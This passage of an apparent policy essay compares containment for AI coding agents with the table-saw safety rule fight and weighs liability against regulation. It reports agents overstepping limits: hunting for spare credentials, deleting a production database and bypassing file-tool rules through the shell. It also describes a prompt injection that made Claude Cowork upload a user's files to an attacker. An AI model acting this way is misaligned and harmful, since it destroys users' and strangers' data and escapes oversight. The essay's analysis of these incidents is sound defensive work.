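Users can sometimes reasonably take less care when a guard is in place. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 percent were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage. But a user who relaxes because of a sandbox may overlook risks it doesn't cover, such as the agent sending email or canceling a stranger's booking. The stranger, like Peltzman's pedestrian, is then harmed because someone else felt protected and took less care.

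### When the user has done nothing wrong

A court can examine what the saw owner did in removing a guard, or what the factory did in cutting a hole in a gate, but an agent's user may have done nothing comparable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an employee who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete the ones that matched. The employee may have wanted to delete only local copies. People give their colleagues requests this vague every day.

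Anthropic also describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching through files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. Anthropic calls such agents "overeager" because they try to help but go beyond what the user would approve.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or could be misused to do so. They excluded cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Failures in the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of the reports, mostly because the user had approved everything automatically. The other 185 showed no such failure. The model contributed to 168 reports and the agent software around it to 218, with many reports counted more than once. Public complaints can't show how common each failure is, and people who complain may leave out their own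 mistakes.

Some of these users had given explicit instructions. In 38 reports, the model ignored them. In 28, the software had dropped the instructions from the model's working text when it shortened a long session to save space. A user has no obvious way to prevent this, and a warning to "give clear instructions" would not have helped.

The law of misuse assumes that a product does what its user makes it do, so an accident comes either from a defect or from how someone used the product. That law can still apply when a user turns off approval prompts and the agent then oversteps. A court could reduce the user's damages for removing a check that might have caught the mistake. But it shouldn't treat the whole accident as misuse, because a user who turns off the prompts hasn't asked the agent to delete a database. Leaving the prompts on wouldn't have guaranteed safety either. When Anthropic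 examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it found seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

*Robinson* applies least well when the agent itself gets around the guard. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a rule governed the agent's built-in tools for reading, writing or deleting files but not its command line. An agent blocked from deleting a file with the built-in tool could still delete it with a shell command. Reed-Prentice escaped liability because its customer had cut a hole in the gate. Here nobody has altered the product, so the maker would have to defend a guard that its own agent can bypass.

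## What containment costs and what harm it prevents

A rule that covers an agent's file tools but not its command line fails because it checks how the agent requests an action, not what the action does. Lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness. The code editor Zed lets users ban any command that starts with "git," but its developers admit that an agent can put the same command in a script and run the script. Containment enforces the limit in the operating system, in the network, or at the service that holds the data, so the limit applies however the agent makes the request.

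### The operating-system sandbox

When an agent runs a command in a sandbox, the operating system limits that process to a list of files and connections. The same limits apply to any script or other program the process starts. Macs have a built-in system for this called Seatbelt, and agents on Linux mostly use Bubblewrap. With the usual settings, the agent can change files in the project folder and almost nowhere else.

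That limit would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent read a token from a file and sent Railway a message, without deleting anything on PocketOS's computer. Sandboxes commonly let an agent read most of the machine, so a sandbox would probably not have hidden the token either. On October 1, 2026, Cursor added an option to ask before the agent reads files outside the project, but left it off by default, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*.

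Users can't easily restrict agents themselves. Alpert (2025), in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, points out that desktop systems offer no good way to keep an agent out of the password manager, the bank and a few files of keys while giving it access to everything else.

A sandbox also doesn't restrict what people run outside it. Zed gives the example of an agent that adds a malicious build script to a project. When the developer later compiles the project in an ordinary terminal, the script runs with the developer's full access.

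### The network allowlist

A network allowlist blocks every connection except those to named sites. This layer could well have saved the database. Cursor's built-in list, as of November 2026, consists mostly of sites that distribute software packages and doesn't include Railway. A sandboxed command to Railway would have failed unless PocketOS had added the address.

But nobody outside PocketOS knows which settings it used. According to Cursor's documentation from May 2026, any command on the user's list of trusted commands ran immediately, outside the sandbox. The agent sent its deletion with curl, a common program for web requests, so if the user had put curl on that list, the sandbox would not have limited its network access. Claude Code has a similar gap. Anthropic explains that a user who approves curl in advance also approves running it again outside the sandbox after the sandbox has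 blocked it.

Attackers can steal data through an approved site. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack on Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key to Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The upload went through because Cowork needs Anthropic's service to work, so that service was on the allowlist. The company concluded that approving a site allows the use of every function available there, and it now rejects requests that carry a key other than the user's.

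### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A token that could edit web domains but not delete data would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. One that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's connector for AI tools has the user log in through a browser and choose which projects to open, then issues short-lived tokens without storing any on the computer.

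Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes a way to keep credentials from the agent. The agent sends its request without a credential, and a proxy adds one on the way out. This prevents the agent from leaking the credential, but the agent can still misuse the access the proxy gives it.

Narrow permissions can also stop legitimate work. In the experiments in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), an agent with no restrictions completed 72 of 75 software repairs, and one whose permissions depended on where each instruction came from completed 68. Overly narrow permissions directly caused only two of the restricted agent's seven failures. Its permissions let three planted attacks through, compared with 33 in 75 runs when every source of instructions shared one list of permissions.

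A list of permissions can't prevent harm from an action the task requires. An agent that handles refunds, for example, must be able to issue them. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker suggests a fixed rule outside the agent that limits each order to one refund of no more than the purchase price. Brooker works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, which sells a product that enforces rules like this. At Andrew's gym, the equivalent rule would let an account cancel only its own bookings. The booking service could enforce that easily, since it records which account each booking belongs to.

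### Approval for irreversible acts

Codex always asks for approval before using a connected tool labeled "destructive", according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The tool's maker has to supply that label. A plain web request like the one at PocketOS has no label, but Codex would normally have asked before making that request because it needed network access.

Crane wants the service itself to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to the account's owner. This would have worked at PocketOS whichever agent the company used. But it would also stop the unattended scripts that Railway was trying to protect.

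Claude Code's auto mode uses a second AI model to approve actions. Under Anthropic's default rules, this reviewer should block the deletion of a database that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it was also meant to block searches for spare credentials. The PocketOS agent searched for spare credentials and deleted such a database. The reviewer missed some real oversteps in those tests, so it would probably, though not certainly, have blocked the deletion. It also wrongly blocked about one harmless action in 250, and the agent usually found another way.

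*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs a command in a sandbox and judges it by its effects. This adds about half a second to a command it allows and a second and a half to one it blocks. Unlike a one-line prompt, a trial run can show what a script would do to local files. It is less useful for a deletion at Railway, because a local copy of the project doesn't include Railway's servers.

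### Snapshots and undo

A snapshot is a copy of the agent's working files, made just before a risky step so that the software can restore them if the step goes wrong. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) tested a prototype that recovered from all 20 failures the experimenters caused. Copying a 250-megabyte project lengthened a software installation from 4.7 seconds to 6.5, an increase of nearly 40 percent, though the paper gives it as 14.5 percent.

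PocketOS needed a way to undo deletions at Railway, where its data was stored. Railway now provides this by delaying deletions for 48 hours, though the delay has caused a little confusion. In August 2026 a customer, meirelon, reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions weren't working. The deletions were working, but the volumes stayed visible during the 48 hours, so the customer had kept deleting them.

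Some of an agent's actions can't be undone. *Help! My coding agent can run code* ranks mistakes from easiest to hardest to reverse: deleting files and database tables, which may have a backup, then spending money, sending an email and revealing a secret. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's medical history.

### What ships switched on

By late 2026, several leading coding agents came with some containment on by default:

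| Product | Active at first use | What the default leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | Sandbox, no network, changes only in the project folder | The user can approve exceptions |
| Cursor | Sandbox for commands that can run in one, short list of sites, AI review of the rest | Reading files outside the project |
| Zed | Sandbox for the terminal and web requests, no network | Other tools, including the one that edits files |
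| Claude Code | AI review of risky actions | The sandbox is off |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine that sees only folders the user has chosen | Damage inside those folders |

The Codex entry is based on OpenAI's June documentation, and the others are from August or later. Cursor made its current mode the recommended default on May 29, five weeks after PocketOS lost its database. Zed turned on its sandbox for everyone in an August release.

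Unlike the other tools, Claude Code relies by default on a model's judgment, which makes a bad command less likely to run but doesn't limit what the command can reach if it does run. Users can turn on a sandbox, but if it fails to start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed another setting. On Windows, the sandbox needs a Linux layer. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, found that support for agent sandboxes was much less mature on Windows than on other systems.

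Anthropic says it doesn't rely on the sandbox because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. A Cursor user made a similar complaint in April 2026. In the forum thread *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, the user wanted to skip the sandbox "because so many things fail there."

Anthropic chose differently for Cowork, running its code in a virtual machine from the start because it reasoned that an office worker shouldn't have to judge a shell command. This took more work. When the whole agent ran inside the machine, any startup failure made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that interacts with the user back outside. Corporate security software also can't monitor activity inside the machine. Still, Cowork shows that a maker can give beginners a stricter default than it gives developers without knowing anything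 about a particular user's data.

Businesses that build their own agents get less help. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells them to isolate workloads, restrict the network and protect credentials on their own. When its own employees use Codex, OpenAI sets the protections itself. Its configuration requires Codex to run in a sandbox, and its network policy requires approval for unfamiliar sites.

### What the guards cost in practice

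A sandbox can save users time, because an agent that can't do much damage doesn't need to ask permission as often. Anthropic found that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. Cursor reported that sandboxed agents stopped 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones, according to *An AI coding agent that can't run shell commands*. Both companies measured their own products, and neither figure includes the time people spend fixing tasks the sandbox broke.

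Independent tests have found costs that vary a good deal with the task. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on 82 tasks under increasingly strict rules:

| Rules | Tasks completed | Cost of running the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted | 82.5% | $41.65 |
| No administrator rights | 77.2% | $46.20 |
| Strict policy based on NIST guidance | 79.3% | $51.67 |

NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency. The differences in completion are close to the variation between repeated runs. The clearer effect is on the bill, which rose by 24 percent under the strict policy. The table makes the guards look somewhat better than they are, because it includes only tasks known to be possible under that policy. Agents almost always failed on tasks that the policy ruled out, so a user whose work includes many of those would lose far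 more than the table shows.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) tested the guards built into four coding agents, using both ordinary tasks and attacks. In one task, Claude Code had to download a package to repair a project's list of software components. Turning on network isolation cut the attacks' success rate from 100 percent to zero, but it also blocked the download, which lowered the score for useful work from 96 to 76 percent. Allowing access to the download site might have recovered some of the loss, but someone would have had to know which site to allow.

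Another guard in the same benchmark, covering tools connected through a common standard called MCP, barely affected useful work, which rose slightly in three agents and fell by 4 points in the fourth. But it gave weaker protection: attacks still succeeded 48 percent of the time on Codex, down from 100 percent, and 67 percent of the time on Claude Code, down from 82 percent.

How much harm a guard prevents also depends on the model it guards. Anthropic paid a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the injections succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 6 percent with automatic review. Against Anthropic's latest models, they succeeded about once in 1,100 attempts with no guard, so auto mode could prevent almost nothing more. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison,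 and the test covered only deliberate attacks, not accidents such as an agent deleting a database while trying to be helpful.

### A break-even example

Learned Hand's formula can determine whether a guard is worth its cost if we add e, the share of the harm that the guard prevents. The guard is worth its cost if B < e × p × L, where B is the guard's yearly cost, p is the yearly chance of an accident without the guard, and L is the loss from an accident. The numbers that follow are invented.

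Suppose a user loses six minutes a week to failed commands and extra prompts caused by a sandbox. Over 48 working weeks that is 4.8 hours, so at $60 an hour, B is $288. If the sandbox prevents 70 percent of the harm and an accident would cost a small firm $20,000, the sandbox is worth using when p, the yearly chance of an accident, is above 288 ÷ (0.7 × 20,000), or about 2.1 percent. For a hobbyist who would lose $500, p would have to be above about 82 percent. Even if the hobbyist values an hour of free time at only $10, the threshold is still about 14 percent.

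Those figures count only the user's own loss. Suppose the firm's accident would also cost its customers $60,000, as a deleted booking database might, and the hobbyist's agent could do $10,000 of damage to strangers:

| Whose losses count | Total loss | Guard pays if the yearly chance exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm only | $20,000 | 2.1% |
| Firm and its customers | $80,000 | 0.5% |
| Hobbyist only | $500 | 82% |
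| Hobbyist and strangers | $10,500 | 3.9% |
| Hobbyist and strangers, but the guard prevents only 20 percent of the strangers' harm | $10,500 | 12% |

The last row reflects that a sandbox protects the user's computer better than it protects other people. If the firm's yearly chance of an accident is 1 percent, the guard prevents $140 of the firm's own expected losses and $560 of everyone's combined. A firm that never has to compensate its customers will sensibly leave the guard off, even though society would be better off with it on.

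The maker has the most influence over the cost of containment, B. If better design reduced the friction from six minutes a week to one, B would fall to $48, and the firm's own threshold would drop from 2.1 percent to about 0.3. The user knows the potential loss, L, far better than the maker. This supports having containment on by default, with the maker working to make it easy to use. Users who have little to lose and cannot hurt anyone else could turn it off.

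Extra model use can matter as much as time. If the 24 percent increase in *Permission Denied* applied to all of an agent's work, someone who spends $1,200 a year running it would pay about $290 more, which would double B.

### No injury count and no pass mark

The example leaves p open because nobody has published a good estimate of it. The CPSC could calculate an injury rate for table saws because hospitals record injuries and the agency had estimated how many saws were in use. For agents, there are no public figures on how many accidents occur or how many hours agents spend with access to something valuable.

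Incident databases don't fill this gap. The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, collect individual cases, largely from the press. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) includes an AI-written summary that lists "significant data loss" among the effects, although Railway recovered the data. The entry is useful for learning that the incident happened and what kind of harm it did. But the incident got into the news because PocketOS's founder wrote a long post that spread, whereas emergency rooms count woodworking injuries whether or not anyone publicizes them.

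Makers could come much closer to estimating p. Anthropic has already published how many of its flagged sessions contained serious harm nobody had asked for. Estimating p from that would also require knowing how many sessions it flagged, how many sessions there were in total, and how much harm its flagging missed.

Agents also have no agreed test like CPSC's 3.5-millimeter limit for saws. NIST asked for public comment on the security of AI agents in January 2026 and announced an initiative on agent standards in February. Both are early steps toward a comparable test. *Permission Denied* shows that researchers can already turn NIST's general security guidance into working restrictions and measure their drawbacks. But a strict policy lists what to restrict without setting a limit on how often an agent may fail.

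Checking whether an agent's behavior meets a pass mark would take a lot of testing. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* reported no successful attacks under network isolation, but it ran only ten trials. If attacks actually succeeded 25 percent of the time, ten trials would still produce no successes about one time in 18. A tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent makes a destructive mistake in fewer than one run in 1,000, and would have to start again when the maker changed the model.

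Fixed limits are easier to test. To check its sandbox, Anthropic tells users to ask Claude to create a file somewhere the sandbox should block. If the file appears, something is wrong. A standard could include a similar test based on the PocketOS accident. The tester would leave a powerful token in an unrelated file, break the login the agent is supposed to use, and have a script on the agent's side try to delete a dummy database. The database should still be there, or be recoverable, regardless of what the model would have chosen to do.

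## Why manufacturers resist required safeguards

Agent makers already have the software to pass a test like that, so getting them to accept a rule that requires it may be harder. Saw makers were in a similar position. CPSC had measured two saws that met its limit, but the Power Tool Institute, whose members sell about 80 percent of American table saws, opposed the rule. Its members and other opponents objected to the cost, SawStop's patents and the effect on small firms. Critics suspected that the large makers mainly feared lawsuits, while opponents of the rule suspected that SawStop wanted it for the money.

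### Retooling and lost sales

A saw with AIM, the system that stops or retracts the blade, needs room for the blade to drop and a frame that can take the shock. The Institute estimated that redesign and retooling would cost each manufacturer $2 million to $10 million on average. Stephen Gass, SawStop's founder, reported costs of about $200,000 for his company's first contractor or cabinet saw (the larger types) and about $700,000 for its first bench saw.

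The Institute estimated the cost per manufacturer and Gass estimated it per model, so their figures conflict less than they seem to. When CPSC estimated the paperwork, it assumed that each firm sold about seven models. Seven new designs at Gass's prices would cost between $1.4 million and $4.9 million, which overlaps the lower part of the Institute's range. Gass added that many models share the same basic structure, so a firm would not pay the full price for each one.

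Even the Institute's highest figure is small per saw for a large company. A hypothetical maker that sold 50,000 saws a year for ten years would recover $10 million by adding $20 to each. Two firms estimated in 2012 that the extra parts would cost $58 and $74 a saw, but the Institute predicted a total increase of $100 to $800 a saw, before royalties. CPSC based its high estimate for bench saws on the midpoint of that range, $450, which it adjusted for inflation to $651. It adjusted $800 to $1,002, and the same rate would raise $450 to only about $564, so CPSC probably overstated the cost.

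Lost sales were a better reason to object. The Institute's members mostly make bench saws, and CPSC's figures imply that bench saw sales would fall by 19 percent at the low cost estimate and 57 percent at the high one. A company can charge its remaining customers for the brake, but it can't recover the profit on saws it no longer sells. In public, the Institute argued that the rule would make cheap saws unaffordable for most consumers. That concern was fair, and it also matched the members' commercial interest. The largest makers could have survived the loss, since table saws probably brought in less than 1 percent of their revenue.

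Some of the industry's technical objections were sound, but others failed. Bosch noticed that the wording of the 2017 proposal would let a maker move the test probe toward the blade at an angle that produced a shallower cut, so CPSC rewrote it. Bosch also warned that AIM might not work on building sites without properly grounded outlets, but CPSC disconnected the ground on a SawStop saw and found that the system still worked. The Institute said bench saws last 7.5 years instead of 10, but that would slightly strengthen the case for the rule, because the same number of injuries would come from fewer saws.

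### The patents and the Bosch saw

The monopoly objection had better evidence, because a saw could meet the proposed safety standard and still be illegal to sell. Bosch's REAXX saw passed CPSC's test without SawStop's brake. In July 2015 SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block imports that infringe patents. In January 2017 the agency found that the REAXX infringed two SawStop patents and barred Bosch from importing and selling it.

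CPSC answered that two of SawStop's patents had since expired, that Felder had developed another system, and that makers would have three years to license or invent something. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* adds that Altendorf sells a saw that avoids the patents. But both companies put their systems on large sliding saws, which doesn't prove that a company could do the same on a $200 bench saw. CPSC also acknowledged that the existing suppliers might have significant market power for a time.

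Early on, SawStop asked makers for a royalty of about 8 percent of the wholesale price, or $24 on a saw that wholesales for $300. That was less than the cost of the extra parts. Makers could refuse to license the technology at that time. But under the rule, a maker without a license or its own safety system would have had to stop selling table saws, so SawStop could have asked for much more. CPSC said it couldn't estimate the royalty. Some commenters wanted the agency to open the technology to everyone, but it had no legal power to license patents.

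In February 2024, SawStop agreed to share one remaining key patent if CPSC adopted the rule. This was a substantial concession, but it covered only one patent out of more than 100 and did not satisfy the critics. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance news site, reports that lawmakers from both parties objected that year to a rule built around one manufacturer's technology.

In September 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that the "sole patent holder" had proposed the regulation, "using rulemaking to eliminate competition." He was giving his own views, not the FTC's, according to State AG Report's *FTC Chairman Submits Regulatory Reform Recommendations to OMB*, though the FTC made the same complaint about a sole patent holder in its press release. CPSC had announced the withdrawal four weeks earlier, during Ferguson's review of anticompetitive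 regulations.

Sally Greenberg, head of the National Consumers League, replied that the rule was "technology neutral" (quoted in Adams, *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*). The rule's text is neutral, and Ferguson's phrase "sole patent holder" overlooks Felder. But the Bosch case shows that a neutral test can still favor one company if that company's patents cover the most practical ways to pass.

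### The burden on small firms

CPSC counted 23 firms that supplied table saws to the American market, seven of them small. A small firm spreads the cost of a redesign over fewer sales. If it sold 500 saws a year for ten years, a $700,000 redesign would add $140 to each, compared with $20 for the large maker in the earlier example. The difference may be smaller in practice, because most small firms sell contractor and cabinet saws, for which Gass gave the lower figure. Many also have their saws made in Taiwan or China by factories that may serve several brands and could split the cost among them.

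Small firms would also have had to pay royalties to a competitor. In *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws*, the SBA Office of Advocacy asked CPSC to include all available information on licensing costs. The request was reasonable because the royalty could determine whether a small firm stayed in the market. CPSC considered exempting contractor and cabinet saws, which would have spared most small manufacturers but left more than a third of the injuries unaddressed.

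The firms that gave figures to the CPSC earned 1 to 8 percent of their revenue from table saws. Leaving that market would hurt them but probably wouldn't put them out of business.

### The fear of lawsuits

If one major company sold saws with active injury mitigation (AIM), people injured by other saws could cite that company's saws in court as evidence that a safer design was practical. Every maker without AIM would then be easier to sue, including over saws it had already sold. Each company would therefore face less legal risk if none of them adopted AIM.

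SawStop accused the industry of acting on this motive in an antitrust suit filed in February 2014. The federal appeals court decision in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (Fourth Circuit, 2015) sets out the allegations. SawStop demonstrated a prototype in August 2000, and several makers were impressed enough to discuss licenses. In October 2001, during the Power Tool Institute's annual meeting, representatives of the saw makers allegedly met separately and agreed that either all of them would adopt the technology or none would. According to SawStop, they chose none so that they could keep telling juries the technology was not viable.

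The licensing talks then failed. In January 2002, Ryobi had accepted a royalty starting at 3 percent, but stopped replying after SawStop asked it to correct a minor ambiguity in the agreement. Black & Decker offered 1 percent and wanted SawStop to accept liability for various risks.

A trial judge dismissed SawStop's whole suit in 2014, but an appeals court voted two to one to revive the boycott claim against some of the makers. At that stage the judges had to assume that SawStop's allegations were true, and the majority stressed that it was not endorsing them. Judge Wilkinson, who dissented, thought each maker could have had its own ordinary business reasons for turning down an expensive and unproven technology. He also pointed out that some makers had kept negotiating after the supposed agreement, which one would not expect in a boycott. The majority replied that those makers could have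 negotiated without intending to reach a deal, to help hide the boycott.

The Fourth Circuit's *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018) describes a February 2001 talk by a Black & Decker representative on how defense lawyers might keep evidence about SawStop out of product liability trials. SawStop's vice president, who was there, understood him to mean that the industry could call the technology unviable as long as nobody adopted it. At the October meeting, the Institute's members voted to pool their test data and develop a rival finger-sensing system. SawStop called the resulting joint venture a smokescreen, but the members may simply have wanted to avoid paying royalties.

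The suit failed because SawStop filed it too late. Antitrust claims must be filed within four years, and the licensing talks had collapsed by June 2002. SawStop argued that the makers had hidden their agreement until February 2010, when a former Ryobi engineer testified about the vote during the *Osorio* trial. But Gass had told a newspaper in 2004 that saw makers were colluding, and a law firm had warned him about the deadline in 2006. In April 2018 the court held that SawStop had known enough to sue by 2003 at the latest. No court decided whether the boycott had taken place. Reinhart, a law firm that defended the makers, put the claim at $200 million before the tripling that antitrust law allows.

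A company that has already sold millions of products without a guard may have a reason to keep that guard from becoming normal, even if it has no agreement with other companies. This complicates the case for maker liability, because supporters expect the threat of damages to push companies toward better guards. The *Osorio* ruling weakened this incentive to resist by allowing a plaintiff to rely on a safer design that nobody was selling yet. Liability could also discourage adoption more directly. According to Woodworking Network, saw makers feared lawsuits if the brake failed.

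### The failed votes on the voluntary standard

Makers could have accepted AIM without a federal rule by adding it to UL's voluntary standard. SawStop proposed this in December 2002, and UL's table saw panel rejected it. UL held ballots on similar proposals in 2015 and 2016. Each would have allowed a cut of up to 4 millimeters in a test much like CPSC's. CPSC staff wrote in support of both, but both failed.

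CPSC didn't report who had voted against the proposals or why. The Institute later said the ballots had required tests at several speeds, including faster ones, and criticized CPSC for testing at only one. UL still thought the technology would reduce injuries, and in July 2017 it published a voluntary test method for makers.

SawStop alleged in its lawsuit that the saw makers controlled the standards panel through their employees and friendly consultants and had agreed to vote as a bloc on the 2002 proposal. The Fourth Circuit dismissed this claim in 2015. It held that companies may use a standards body's ordinary procedures to pursue their own interests. It also saw little harm to competition in the panel's refusal to require SawStop's technology, since SawStop could still sell its own saws. This is a sensible limit on antitrust law, but it means a voluntary standard is unlikely to require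 an expensive guard if enough of the companies that would pay for it vote no.

### SawStop's interest in the rule

SawStop stood to gain a lot from the rule. Its founders petitioned CPSC in April 2003, before the company had sold any saws. A rule then would have forced the whole industry to license SawStop's patents or invent a way around them. Gass, a patent lawyer, also gave more than $40,000 to the campaigns of California legislators while seeking a similar law there, and he testified as an expert for injured users suing his competitors. Wilkinson wrote that SawStop was the one acting against competition, by seeking through the courts "a monopoly for their product" that it had not won in the market.

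In SawStop's defense, it had offered its technology to the major makers before asking anyone to require it, and it built its own saws only after they declined. Its financial interest in the rule also became less clear. SawStop's cheapest saw cost $900, while CPSC expected the cheapest saws under the rule to cost a little over $400. If the 2024 patent offer had worked as intended, SawStop would have faced many cheaper competitors with the same safety feature, though it would still have had a long head start and its other patents.

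SawStop's profit motive is a good reason to check the numbers it supplied, though it doesn't show that the rule was a bad idea. Those numbers included the low estimate of costs for bench saws, the likely speed of a hand and the record of activations without a severe injury. CPSC could compare SawStop's cost estimate with the Institute's, and it measured the depth of cut itself, but it had no similar check on how well the system worked in real accidents.

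### AI companies on both sides

AI companies have also divided over safety rules. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Leading the Future, a new network of political committees, was starting with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network favors a single national policy over separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Andreessen Horowitz argues that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development, an approach that would make users more responsible.

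Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. It had also endorsed California's SB 53, a 2025 bill on safety disclosures by large developers. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against the bill. OpenAI took a middle position, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had already accepted comparable federal or European commitments.

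Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlining legislation for the leading laboratories that would require risk assessments, outside testing and on-site evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a laboratory might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that companies influence the rules that govern them for their own benefit, often against competitors.

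Sacks's charge resembles the one against SawStop, but Anthropic's advantage would be less direct. It has no patent on risk assessments or outside testing, so its rivals wouldn't have to pay it royalties. The waiting period would slow Anthropic too, and would do the most harm to whichever laboratory was ahead. The charge is more convincing for future competitors, because a company with a large safety staff can absorb the cost of assessments and inspections more easily than a newcomer can. Small companies that only build agents on other firms' models would have less to fear from rules aimed at the leading laboratories.

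Amodei's proposals also concern the development of powerful models and would not necessarily require guards on agent tools. A laboratory could follow all of them and still sell a coding agent with its sandbox off, as Anthropic does with Claude Code.

### Which motives carry over to agents

The cost of retooling is a much weaker objection for software. An agent maker has no production line to change, and it can build a guard with the isolation tools for macOS and Linux, then copy it for almost nothing. One company's patents are also unlikely to block every guard, since OpenAI, Cursor and Zed all ship sandboxes that are on by default. A maker that couldn't use one method could often use another, such as access tokens with narrower permissions or delayed deletion.

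Makers of agent tools have more reason to fear losing customers than saw makers do, because AIM does nothing noticeable during an ordinary cut, while a sandbox can interrupt legitimate work several times a day. If only one maker adds a strict guard, it may lose impatient users to a competitor that leaves it out. This can also give a maker a selfish reason to support a rule requiring the guard, because competitors could no longer win those users by omitting it.

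The fear of lawsuits applies only partly to makers of AI agents. Several companies already ship a default sandbox, so the others can no longer protect themselves by keeping it off the market. Someone harmed by an agent without one can point to Codex as evidence that a default sandbox is practical. A maker may still hesitate to advertise a guard in case customers rely on it and sue when it fails. Crane's complaint about Cursor's advertised guardrails shows how that could happen.

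Open-source makers may have the best case for an exemption. A saw company can raise its prices, but a volunteer who gives away agent software has no revenue to pay for compliance. Copying an existing open-source sandbox might cost little, but testing and legal advice could cost far more. CPSC estimated that certificates for the saw rule would cost the whole industry less than $2,300 a year, excluding the tests themselves. An agent might need new tests whenever its model changed, and users of software such as OpenClaw choose the model themselves.

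Volunteers could stop maintaining their agents if a rule required thousands of test runs for each model, leaving old copies in use without security fixes. They could much more easily meet a rule that required checks only of fixed limits, such as whether the agent can delete a dummy database with a token it finds.

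## Lawsuits after the harm or rules before it

A rule based on the dummy-database test would apply before an agent reached any customer. A lawsuit comes after somebody has lost a real database, though the prospect of one may lead a maker to build the same guard in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two routes and named four factors that decide which works better:

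- whether the government or the private parties know more about the risk
- whether the injurer could pay for all the harm
- whether anyone would sue
- how much each route costs to run

The first and last factors usually favor liability. A company that expects to pay damages can use its own information to decide which guards are worth building, and courts spend time only on accidents that happen, while a regulator has to check everyone. The other two favor regulation. A company with $1 million in assets has no more to lose from a $10 million accident than from a $1 million one, and a company that expects half its victims never to sue will count only half the harm. Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, but that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules.

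### The four factors applied to agents

Agent makers know more than any regulator about how their products fail, because they hold the logs. A government that wrote rules in 2025 might well have required an approval prompt before every risky command, and Anthropic's later experiment with paid testers suggests that this rule would have locked in a weak guard. This is a good argument against rules that require a particular guard, but a weaker one against rules that set a result, as CPSC's 3.5-millimeter limit did. Makers also have less of an advantage with rare and very large accidents, which no company has seen often enough to estimate.

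Makers vary widely in their ability to pay damages. A leading laboratory could compensate PocketOS many times over, but a volunteer who gives away agent software could not cover the loss, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

The chance of a lawsuit varies just as much. PocketOS knew within hours what it had lost and which companies were involved, while the stranger on the gym's waiting list will probably never sue anyone.

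The cost of administering a rule depends on what the rule requires. Checking that an agent can't delete a dummy database is cheap, but 3,000 test runs for every new model would be expensive. Polinsky and Shavell pointed out that lawsuits are expensive too.

So liability works fairly well when a commercial agent causes a business to lose its own data. It works badly for small harms to strangers and even worse for catastrophes.

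### Why the two work better together

A government can use both lawsuits and safety rules. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) considers a case where the regulator lacks perfect information and the injurer may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. In this model, neither approach is necessarily better, and using both is generally better than using either alone.

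Suppose, for example, that two agents have the same number of users. Without guards, one causes $100 of harm per user each year and the other $1,000. A basic guard costs $20 per user and prevents half the harm, while a full guard costs $100 and prevents 80 percent. The regulator can't tell the two agents apart, so it has to set one rule for both. Victims collect only 30 percent of their losses, because many can't identify the maker.

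| Approach | Low-risk agent | High-risk agent | Combined cost per pair of users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability alone | No guard, $100 | Full guard, $300 | $400 |
| Basic guard required, no liability | Basic guard, $70 | Basic guard, $520 | $590 |
| Full guard required, no liability | Full guard, $120 | Full guard, $300 | $420 |
| Basic guard required, with liability | Basic guard, $70 | Full guard, $300 | $370 |

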